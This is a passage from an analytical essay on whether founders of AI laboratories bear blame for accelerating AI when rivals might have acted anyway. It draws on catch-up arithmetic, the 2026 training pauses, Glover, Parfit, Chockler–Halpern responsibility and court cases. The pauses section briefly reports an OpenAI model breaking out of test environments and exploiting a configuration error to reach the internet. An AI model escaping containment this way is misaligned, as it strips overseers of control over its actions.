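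L / (s − 1) years

If the late world starts three years after the early one (L = 3) and works twice as fast (s = 2), it catches up three years after it starts, having done the work that took the early world six years. The early world's remaining lead when dangerous AI arrives depends on how much work that AI requires.

| Years from start to dangerous AI in the early world | Early world arrives | Late world arrives | Delay that remains |
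|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | year 2 | year 4 | 2 years |
| 4 | year 4 | year 5 | 1 year |
| 6 | year 6 | year 6 | none |

For longer periods, the formula predicts that the late world would overtake the early one, which makes no sense. The late world learns faster only because it has unused chips, money or ideas, so it should slow to the ordinary pace once it has used them up.

By the same arithmetic, the commenter's ten-year gap would shrink to under four years if the late world did 20 years' work in less than 14, which requires *s* to be a little over 1.4. That speed isn't extreme, but something would have to produce it.

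Cheaper chips would make up only part of a three-year delay. If the computation a dollar buys grows 1.4x a year, the same budget buys 2.7 times as much after three years. But frontier developers increased training compute about fivefold a year, so 2.7x is only about seven and a half months of that growth. To make up the other 28 months, companies would mainly have to raise their budgets faster than they actually did. They had the cash, and the computing power of newly sold AI chips grew about sixfold in 2023, which shows how fast buyers can move when they are convinced. But data centers and chip factories take longer to build, and there would have been fewer of both without an earlier AI boom.

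A commenter on Conjecture's post, apparently Christiano, expected a similar loss of momentum. He guessed that making AI look a year more advanced would bring AGI forward by half a year, because some processes, such as chip progress and training new researchers, take time however impressive the models are. He imagined that if OpenAI had built GPT-3 in 2010, ten years early, AI would have reached its 2023 level in perhaps 2018, five years early. He also thought a year close to the arrival of dangerous AI was more useful for safety than an earlier one, so losing an early year in exchange for an extra half year near that point could break even if the later time was twice as useful.

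The research group AI Impacts had looked for this kind of slowdown in data on AI and other technologies. One of its researchers reported in the same discussion that large advances did not seem to change the rate of progress afterward, which fits the constant-lead model better than the shrinking-lead one. But the researcher called the work very preliminary, had done no rigorous statistics, and still guessed that faster progress now means slower progress later.

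### An imagined history without the safety movement

David Manheim's story *The Counterfactual Quiet AGI Timeline* describes the late start most fully. In it, Yudkowsky never influences the people who founded DeepMind and OpenAI, and neither those companies nor Anthropic exist. AlexNet still wins the ImageNet contest, but companies start buying GPUs on a large scale years later than they did in reality. The transformer still comes out of machine translation research, and Google, Microsoft and a few Chinese laboratories use it for search, advertising and customer service.

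By 2021 cloud companies are quietly selling language models somewhat better than GPT-2. Nobody trains them on human preferences, because that is expensive and customers can write their own rules about tone. Then hobbyists train much larger models on stolen data and get much better results, but can't afford to continue. The big companies copy the idea without announcing it, and by early 2027 they are spending billions on training, using 2027 chips rather than 2024 ones.

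In 2028 this counterfactual world has nearly caught up with *AI 2027*, a forecast in which AI surpasses human researchers by late 2027. The public discovered language models more than two years late, but the dangerous systems are at most about a year behind. Few people have thought about what could go wrong, and the companies already depend on AI agents they do not understand. In Manheim's view, removing the safety-minded laboratories would therefore have gained little time and would have made AI development in the final years faster and more careless.

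Manheim writes that "none of this is evidence", and he chose details that help the late world catch up. In his story, ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, licenses its technology to several other firms during the pandemic, so chips are plentiful when the boom comes. The licensing has nothing to do with the safety community, and a reader noticed that the story might need more than one departure from real history. Without the extra chips, the late world might take longer to catch up.

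Another reader thought even Manheim's world was too different from ours. The reader argued that thinking computers were already a common theme in science fiction and philosophy classes, so ambitious engineers would have pursued them anyway, and progress by 2025 might have been six months to a year behind. Manheim answered that technologies can stall when nobody is excited about them, and said people had abandoned solar power for a couple of decades. But the delay he describes depends on the companies noticing fairly soon that larger models work. If they had missed it for 20 years, the delay would have been much longer.

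### Learning alone and learning in order

The speed *s* is hard to estimate from the lags of real latecomers, because they all had someone to follow. Meta had better chips than OpenAI when it copied GPT-3, but it also had OpenAI's paper, and DeepSeek had the example of o1. A world without OpenAI that started later would have the better chips but no such examples, so it would catch up more slowly than Meta or DeepSeek did.

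A late world also can't skip steps that depend on one another. The attention mechanism came in 2014, the transformer in 2017, the first GPT in 2018 and the scaling laws in 2020. If half of the early world's time went into steps that nobody could speed up, the late world could progress at most twice as fast, even if the other half took no time. If four-fifths went into such steps, it could progress at most 1.25 times as fast, and closing a three-year gap would take at least 12 years.

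The commenter who expected a quick catch-up accepted this. They wrote that the late world would take as long as ours only if a surprisingly large amount of progress had come from insights that build on one another, and they thought most of it came from better hardware and trying things at random. Hooker's history supports this view for the early period, since researchers had most of the parts of neural networks by 1989 and then waited for the chips. The transformer came from Google researchers with no tie to the safety community. In a world with a late start, such researchers would have kept publishing, so many of the steps would already be done when the race began. The refinements since 2018 are harder to square with the commenter's view, because the accused laboratories discovered many of them while building very large models.

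Conjecture raised a different objection. It thought GPT-2 and GPT-3 had committed the field to very large general-purpose language models, and that without them researchers might have built systems from many smaller networks, or from explicit symbols and rules. In that case, it would mean little to say the field was "catching up" until researchers returned to large models or found something as good. The steps Nvidia, Google and Microsoft were already taking in 2019 make a complete change of direction unlikely, but they don't show how quickly anyone would have committed fully to scaling.

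### The pauses of 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic held back some of their work. These pauses are a small test of whether frontier AI progress slows when a leading company slows down.

Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI slowed down after its models broke out of test environments. In August it paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold while it continued with smaller ones. According to 刘 (2026), in *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, Altman said new models would still come out soon but the pause would affect later releases. The same report gives OpenAI's estimate that monitoring uses extra compute equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use. Monitoring continues to use this extra compute after a pause ends.

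In September an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet, and the company stopped training its most capable models. It resumed training on October 1, after 11 days (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). During the pause, OpenAI had AI agents attack its defenses and fixed the flaws they found (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*). It also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

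Anthropic paused for longer, postponing pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Its chief executive announced the delay on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the sequel to a September essay calling for slower AI development. Lotz (2026) covered the announcement in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Anthropic said it wanted better security for the model and better alignment, and that no incident had caused the delay.

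A slowdown of this size would be hard to detect because tests of AI models are not precise enough to separate it from ordinary differences between releases. If capability doubles every eight months, losing 11 days leaves a developer about 3% below where it would have been, and losing six weeks leaves it about 11% below. Anthropic's delay also could not have shown up in released models by early December 2026, because the affected model had not started training.

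Releases continued. OpenAI skipped GPT-6.1 Astra but launched GPT-6.2 Astra and a companion model, GPT-6.2 Sol, on November 17, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a skeptical commentary, notes that Anthropic released models on September 22 and November 9. It also complains that no outsider can check when Anthropic originally meant to start pretraining. It still accepts that there was some delay, because Anthropic mentioned one of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk.

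Google did not pause in any visible way. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), from the partisan site Freedom Bunker, counts four new Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18. Google says the last of them ranks first on an index of coding agents. This shows a rival was ready to take customers or prestige from the companies that slowed down. Google must have started developing those models before the pauses, so the releases do not show that the pauses caused it to speed up.

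If the leading AI company pauses for *d* months and its nearest rival is *g* months behind, the frontier is delayed by the smaller of *d* and *g*. Amodei, quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), says the gap between American companies is usually a few months at most, and their lead over Chinese models is usually six to 12 months at most. If Anthropic leads by a few months, a six-week pause would delay the frontier by the full six weeks. A year-long pause would delay it only by the length of Anthropic's lead, unless its rivals paused too.

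Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei later wrote that the company probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so. Rivals closed much of the gap, although a company can still use a finished model internally while holding it back.

UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic expects to recover some of the time lost to the delay, but far from all of it, because it continued smaller experiments. Staff changes could slow the company for longer, since dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees were following them.

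Another measure delays the use of new AI models in AI research. Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help build later ones, and Amodei wants a law requiring 60 to 90 days. If a new generation otherwise takes eight months, the 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by at most 6%, and the proposed law would lengthen it by at most about 25% to 37%. The real effect would be smaller, since researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited.

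These pauses happened when several companies were within months of one another, so they are weak evidence of what restraint would have achieved in 2020. Even with OpenAI's GPT-3 paper to learn from, no one else announced a similar model until a year later. If OpenAI had delayed training and publishing GPT-3 by six months, the first such model would probably have appeared six months later.

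## Blame and credit when others would have acted

Even if other people would have built equally capable AI at about the same time, the defense would still depend on the claim that nobody deserves blame for an outcome that would have happened without them. Philosophers have tested this claim on cases of weapons research and murder, and judges on cases of fires and coal mines. Few of them accept it without conditions.

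### The scientist who takes the weapons job

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the excuse in his 1975 paper "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (translated into Polish as Glover, 2003). One of his examples is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that his country should not do such research but says, correctly, that somebody else will take the job if he turns it down. Glover observes that the same reasoning would excuse almost anything, even working as a hired killer, since someone else is always willing to do it.

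But he doesn't conclude that the excuse always fails. He judges acts by their consequences, which would give no reason to refuse if refusing really changed nothing. He thinks people who use the excuse usually leave out some consequences. A scientist who refuses weapons work can look for useful research instead, whereas the other applicants probably don't choose their work for its usefulness. Refusing on principle can make weapons work less respectable among colleagues, and someone who accepts the job will look like a hypocrite if he campaigns against it. Some of these effects also reinforce themselves in what Glover calls spirals, as when people sell a currency because others are selling it.

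Founding a laboratory has larger side effects than taking a job. A scientist who fills a vacancy leaves the number of weapons researchers unchanged, but the founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic created new positions, raised new money and made AGI a more respectable goal. Each laboratory also helped bring about the next, since OpenAI's founders were reacting to Google's purchase of DeepMind and Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. The excuse that others would have acted fits an engineer who joins a large laboratory in 2026 much better than it fits the founders.

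Glover admits that side effects won't always settle the matter, and that a scientist with no influence, a large family and no other job offers might be right to take the weapons job. Some people would still refuse, on what Glover calls the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist's remark that lies may come into the world, but not through him. Anyone who accepts this principle can condemn work on dangerous AI without asking what others would have done. Glover distrusts it because a person who refuses to take part in wrongdoing may leave others to suffer the consequences. Safety researchers who joined laboratories make a similar complaint about those who stayed out, arguing that if they had stayed out too, less careful people would have done the work.

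### Small shares of a large effect

Most people who work on AI can claim that their own contribution is tiny, which is weaker than claiming that it makes no difference. Glover answers with a story about 100 bandits who raid a village where 100 people are each about to eat a bowl of 100 beans. Each bandit steals one villager's lunch. The next week the bandits have moral doubts, so each takes one bean from every bowl instead. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit believes that he has harmed nobody, but the villagers are as hungry as before.

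Glover imagines 100 bandits who each steal one bean from each of 100 villagers, so that no villager would notice any single bandit's theft but all of them lose their lunch. He concludes that if 100 such acts together cause a noticeable harm, each act causes a hundredth of it, which he calls the principle of divisibility. The principle does not apply to elections, where an extra vote for a candidate who has already won adds nothing. The date of advanced AI is more like the beans, because each contribution can bring it a little closer.

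Suppose that 1,000 employees of a laboratory together brought dangerous AI forward by a year. On average, each of them took away about nine hours of the world's time to prepare. If nine in ten of them had taken jobs that equally good people would otherwise have filled, and those people had worked outside AI instead, the average would fall to less than an hour. Replaceability therefore reduces the average share but doesn't remove it.

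An hour is a small loss for one person, but everyone in the world loses it. A discussion of Parfit's work in the New Statesman raises the question of whether 1,000 mild headaches equal one life-threatening illness, which casts doubt on adding up harms in this way. The doubt is less serious for lost time, because an hour of safety research has a very small chance of preventing a disaster, and that chance is worth something if the disaster could kill billions of people.

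### Wrongs that people do together

Derek Parfit gave a different answer to the excuse in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (Petersson 2004) explains two cases Parfit relied on. In the first, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot would have killed him. In the second, a person shoots a man dead after someone else has already done something that would soon have killed him. Neither shooter in the first case made a difference to whether the man died, and the shooter in the second shortened his life by only a few minutes.

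Parfit held that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone, even if the act harms no one on its own. He meant the smallest set of acts without which the victim would not have been harmed. By this reasoning, all the companies that raced to build dangerous AI could have acted wrongly, even if the race would have continued if any one of them had dropped out.

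Other philosophers disputed both the principle and how to apply it. Frank Jackson argued that consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, should look only at what each act changes. Petersson argues that a shooter's act could be wrong because of its own tendency to kill, so Parfit's cases don't show that merely belonging to a group matters, though he leaves open whether it does. Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Moral Mathematics*, objected that Parfit had assumed it was easy to get from the total effect of a set of acts to each person's responsibility. This is a serious difficulty for AI, because Nvidia's engineers, Google's researchers and OpenAI's founders, among others, all helped produce today's models, and Parfit's principle doesn't divide the blame among them.

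Parfit later changed his mind, writing in a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (Parfit, 1988), that "the mistake was mine". He now thought that the two simultaneous shooters act wrongly together but that neither does individually, considering only what each act changed, because killing is wrong only if it shortens the victim's life. Blame depends instead on what each person had reason to believe. If neither shooter knew about the other, each thought he was ending a life and deserves as much blame as a successful murderer.

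The case is harder when each shooter knows that the other will fire. Parfit then asks why they fired and whether they had agreed to do so. If neither would have fired without the other's agreement, the death was not yet overdetermined when they agreed, so each acted wrongly by agreeing. If they had no agreement but there was the slightest chance that the other would hold back, each should have held back, provided that doing so could not make things worse.

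For AI, Parfit's test depends on what the founders had reason to believe when they made their choices, not on what people know in 2026. Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk in 2015 that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If he had good grounds for thinking that someone else would soon build it, he deserves less blame for starting OpenAI, even if he was mistaken. An unreasonable belief would not excuse him, though, and his grounds look weaker because he has since recalled that hardly anyone took AGI seriously at the time.

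### A number for responsibility

The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a measure in 2004 that falls between full responsibility and none. In *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern), they define a person's degree of responsibility for an outcome as

1 / (k + 1)

where *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that person. Someone who did not help to cause the outcome has no responsibility at all.

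Their main example is a vote among 11 people. If a candidate wins 6–5, each of the six winning voters could have reversed the result alone, so *k* is 0 and each has a responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five others would have to change their votes before any one voter's choice could decide the result, so *k* is 5 and each voter's responsibility is 1/6. These numbers are not shares of a fixed total, since the six voters in the close election have a responsibility of 1 each. Chockler (2016) says in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* that the measure roughly matches how people assign responsibility.

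The measure can be applied to GPT-3, using Ben Cottier's dates for the models that matched it. By the end of 2021, seven other models of at least roughly similar quality had finished training. The table gives OpenAI's responsibility for any such model existing by a given date, under different assumptions about who would have gone ahead without OpenAI's example.

| Outcome | Who would have gone ahead without GPT-3 | *k* | OpenAI's responsibility |
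|---|---|---|---|
| A model existed by the end of 2020 | DeepMind | 1 | 1/2 |
| A model existed by the end of 2021 | the developers of all seven models | 7 | 1/8 |
| A model existed by the end of 2021 | only Google, with PaLM | 1 | 1/2 |
| A model existed by the end of 2021 | nobody | 0 | 1 |

OpenAI's responsibility therefore ranges from an eighth to the whole, depending on how independently its followers acted, and the evidence suggests that most of them were reacting to GPT-3. Its responsibility also depends on the date used to describe the outcome, since an outcome described as happening "by 2040" would have so many possible causes that no company would bear much responsibility for it.

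Responsibility also depends on whether we count companies separately. Chockler and Halpern define the measure for single causes, but suppose we treat OpenAI and DeepMind, both accused laboratories, as one actor. Nobody else had such a model by the end of 2020, so their joint responsibility for that outcome is 1, while each alone has only 1/2. So the safety community as a whole can be responsible for an outcome even if each of its laboratories could have blamed the other.

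The measure is less helpful when one cause takes effect before the others. In Chockler and Halpern's example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's hits first. If the causal model includes only who threw, Suzy's responsibility is 1/2. If it also includes whose rock hit the bottle, hers can be 1 and Billy's is 0. Halpern accepts in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) that there is not necessarily one right model. Since OpenAI trained its model before the others, its critics can reasonably choose the causal model that makes it fully responsible.

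Chockler and Halpern define blame as the responsibility a person should have expected to bear, given what they knew when they acted. In a firing squad of ten where only one rifle is loaded and nobody knows which, the marksman with the bullet is fully responsible for the death and the others are not responsible. But each had a one-in-ten chance of firing the bullet, so each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

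Suppose OpenAI's leaders in 2019 thought it equally likely that all seven other developers would succeed without them by the end of 2021 and that none would. Their degree of blame for the existence of a GPT-3-like model by then would be

½ × ⅛ + ½ × 1 ≈ 0.56

This rule rewards people for believing that others will act, a convenient belief for anyone who wants to go ahead. The paper partly addresses the problem by allowing for what someone should have known. A doctor who never checked a patient's blood pressure cannot escape blame for giving a drug that is dangerous to people with high blood pressure. Similarly, founders who relied on AI being inevitable should have looked for evidence that it was.

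The measure also ignores a person's intentions and other options. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that both are necessary for judging whether an act was morally wrong. OpenAI's founders would want both counted, since they said they were trying to make AI safer.

### Fires, a falling boy and coal

Courts have decided similar cases, but they also aim to compensate victims and discourage carelessness, so their rulings aren't moral verdicts.

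In Kingston v. Chicago & Northwestern Railway (1927), sparks from a locomotive started a fire that merged with another fire of unknown origin and destroyed a man's timber. Either fire alone would have destroyed it. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin held the railroad liable for the whole loss. Otherwise, two careless people who each started a fire could both avoid liability by blaming the other, and the owner would get nothing. The court said that the result might be different if the other fire had been natural or much larger.

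The backup causes in the history of AI were mostly other people who would have chosen to build it, and the court did not let the railroad escape liability by pointing to what someone else had done. Defenders might compare the falling price of chips to a natural fire, since no single person controls it, but people still have to choose to use those chips to train models.

In Dillon v. Twin State Gas & Electric Co. (1932), a 14-year-old boy lost his balance on a bridge in New Hampshire, grabbed an electric company's bare wire to save himself, and died from the shock. The court said that the company's liability depended on what would have happened if the wire had carried no current. If the boy would have fallen to his death, the company had taken only a few moments of his life, too short to have a money value. If he would have survived with injuries, the company owed damages for the life he would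 have had as an injured person.

This approach suits acceleration well because it makes a person answer only for the time they took away. A company that brought AI forward by a week could ask for a verdict close to the one in the falling boy's case, but a year of lost preparation is much harder to treat as worthless. The boy would have died from a fall that he began himself, whereas a person probably started the other fire in the Wisconsin railroad case. If rival companies would have caused the harm, as defenders claim, the railroad case is the closer comparison, and it is stricter on the laboratories.

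Coal companies have often argued that stopping a new mine will not reduce carbon emissions because another mine will supply the coal. Courts have disagreed on this. In 2016 Queensland's Court of Appeal upheld a decision about the proposed Alpha mine that relied on such a finding. The following year, in WildEarth Guardians v. Bureau of Land Management, a US appeals court rejected the government's assumption that other mines would completely replace coal from four new leases in Wyoming. Less supply would normally raise prices, so power companies would burn somewhat less coal. In 2019 a court in New South Wales refused permission for the Rocky Hill mine, partly because the company had not shown that other mines would take its place.

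The American case shows the difference between full and partial replacement. Suppose a mine would produce ten million tonnes of coal, and other mines would make up eight million if it never opened. Others would supply most of the coal, but the mine would still add two million tonnes. Someone who argues that rivals would have replaced OpenAI likewise needs to show how completely and how soon they would have done so.

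### Whether credit disappears too

If other people would have founded the laboratories anyway, other people might also have hired safety teams, studied the risks and warned the public. A defender who argues that replaceability reduces the founders' blame has to accept that it also reduces their credit.

Suppose, for illustration, that founding the laboratories did 100 units of harm and the safety work done in and around them did 60 units of good. If others would have produced nine-tenths of both anyway, the founders added only 10 units of harm and 6 of good. Both amounts are smaller, but the harm still outweighs the good by the same proportion. If others would have produced nine-tenths of the harm but only half of the good, the founders added 10 units of harm and 30 of good, so they did much more good than harm. The defense can therefore change the overall verdict only if the harm was more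 replaceable than the good.

There is some reason to think that safety work was less likely than capabilities work to have happened anyway. Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* points out that investors' money, prestige and the excitement around new models all reward advances in capabilities much more than work on alignment. Rohin Shah disputed that this was how incentives felt to safety researchers, who also face disapproval from effective altruists and rationalists if they work on capabilities. But that disapproval comes from the safety community, so his objection makes it more likely that much of the safety work would not have happened without that community.

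One weakness of the argument is that some safety work has strong commercial backing, because customers want assistants that follow instructions and don't leak their data. RLHF is the clearest example, and it is also the safety method that critics blame most for speeding up AI. The safety work that the market would not have replaced, such as studying how future systems might deceive their makers, mostly has little commercial use.

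The other weakness is that building general AI also had little commercial backing in 2010 and 2015, which is why DeepMind had few investors to choose from. If weak commercial backing makes safety work hard to replace, the same is true of the early laboratories. A defender who uses this test to claim credit for early safety research therefore has to accept more blame for those laboratories.

In the 2026 discussion of programs that recruit and train people for safety work, Oliver Habryka argued that if critics count all three laboratories as results of such programs, they should count the benefits just as broadly. The benefits he listed include a public record of having worried about AI for a long time for altruistic reasons, and being one of the few groups that people turn to when they want to understand what to do about AI. He thought these might outweigh the harm from acceleration, though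 he also considered it quite plausible that the programs had done serious net harm.

His rule makes sense for a funder that wants to know whether a whole program was worthwhile, but it is less suited to judging individuals. Someone who warned the public about AI for 20 years may have done a lot of good, but that doesn't reduce the blame of someone who started a lab, even if both attended the same conferences. Habryka himself thought the main problem was that some of this work undermines the rest. He would separate programs that mostly send people where the incentives favor building more powerful AI from those that put people in jobs where they help others understand what is happening.

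People also use arithmetic like the bandits' to assign credit, often assuming that someone who helps one friend save 100 lives deserves credit for 50. Carter introduces this view in *Dilemmas* through one of Parfit's rescue stories. A hundred miners are trapped, and it takes four rescuers to save them. If one of the four left, a fifth person would step in, and the one who left could save ten other people alone. Leaving would therefore raise the total number of people saved from 100 to 110. Dividing the 100 lives by four gives each rescuer 25, which makes staying seem better than saving ten, so Parfit rejects dividing the total.

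A safety researcher at a large AI laboratory might make the same mistake by claiming a share of everything its safety team achieves, even though another good applicant would have taken the job. The researcher's real contribution is how much better they do the job than that applicant would have, minus the value of any useful work they gave up elsewhere.

### Past and future acceleration

In the same 2026 discussion, a participant expected new safety programs to accelerate AI much less than earlier ones did, now that so many others are involved. They thought that for most programs, the benefit of having more people work on catastrophic risk would far outweigh any acceleration of AI.

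The effect has very likely shrunk, but less time remains before dangerous AI arrives, if it ever does, and a month may now be worth more than it was in 2015. Christiano made a similar assumption when he compared an early year with a later one. A smaller effect on a more valuable period could still do substantial harm.

The presence of many competitors today also does not excuse whoever attracted them. In Parfit's version of the shooting with a prior agreement, the shooters can't defend themselves by saying that once both had decided to fire, neither could have saved the victim. The founders of the accused laboratories are in a similar but milder position. Part of today's competition exists because they showed that large models worked and that chatbots could attract hundreds of millions of users. They can cite that competition to argue that closing one laboratory now would achieve little,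 but it has no bearing on whether they should have opened the laboratory.

Conversely, someone can accept that OpenAI did a great deal to start the race in 2015 and still doubt that shutting it down in 2026 would stop the others.

### One company alone and several together

The laboratories now apply the argument mainly to the future. Companies that believe their product might be catastrophic say they must continue because less careful competitors would otherwise take the lead. In 2022 the blog Astral Codex Ten illustrated this argument by asking whether readers would prefer OpenAI to reach superintelligence in 2040, Facebook in 2044 or China in 2048. It argued that a campaign to shame AI companies would do most harm to the ones capable of shame, which at the time were DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

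With the post's admittedly made-up dates, stopping OpenAI gains four years, and stopping both OpenAI and Facebook gains eight. The argument is about who builds superintelligence and how carefully, and the post concedes that a careful company speeds things up by going first. It also allows that the true dates might be 2030 and 2060, in which case 30 extra years of safety research could matter more than who finishes first.

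Politicians use similar reasoning to defend selling weapons to oppressive governments. *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm* (2020) calls it the inconsequence argument, since it holds that the victims are no worse off than they would have been without the sale. The paper replies that such sales often do make them worse off. Justice Everywhere's *Selling Weapons to Oppressive Regimes* raises a different objection, that governments which sell without conditions intend to sell whether or not the sale makes a difference. The same objection applies to an AI company that would keep building even after learning that its rivals would stop if it did, because such a company isn't relying on overdetermination.

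In July 2026 about 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a statement accepting the laboratories' description of the competitive pressure but disputing their fatalism about it. They wrote that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and that the world lacks the tools to set the pace of AI development across the whole frontier. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. The chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence signed, as did chief scientists and co-founders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reproduced the statement in his newsletter, *Import AI 467*, and called the situation a giant collective action problem, meaning that everyone could gain by acting together but nobody gains by acting alone.

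Parfit's 1988 draft borrows a case with this structure from the philosopher Donald Regan. Two people can each do A or B. The best outcome comes if both do B, the second-best if both do A, and a bad one if they do different things. If both do A, each has done the best they could given the other's choice, yet together they could have done better. Two AI companies deciding whether to race or slow down could be in the same position. The table gives invented values for how good each result is for the world, not for the companies.

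| | The other company slows down | The other company races |
|---|---|---|
| This company slows down | 10 | 0 |
| This company races | 0 | 4 |

Let *p* be the probability that the other company will slow down. Slowing down has an expected value of 10*p*, and racing has an expected value of 4(1 − *p*). Slowing down is the better choice when

10p > 4(1 − p)

which is true whenever *p* is more than about 0.29. A company that is certain its rival will race should race too, but it doesn't need to be certain of cooperation before it slows down. In this example, a chance of one in three is enough.

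The calculation leaves out that real companies can talk to each other, agree on terms, and let outsiders check compliance, each of which raises *p*. A company that races because it expects others to race deserves less blame than one that would race anyway, but it may deserve some blame for failing to make cooperation more likely.

Dario Amodei's September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed steps of this kind: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Neither the essay nor the employees' statement treats the pace of progress as fixed regardless of what anyone does. Anyone who signed the statement would find it hard to argue that the leading companies have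 no control over that pace.

How much control they have depends on who takes part. A company that pauses alone can delay the frontier only by the length of its lead, which Amodei estimates is usually a few months at most. If all the American companies stopped, they could delay it only by their lead over Chinese developers, which he puts at six to 12 months at most. A longer delay would need China's agreement. These estimates make a lone pause look futile, but they also imply that a handful of companies acting together could delay the frontier by several months, and perhaps a year.
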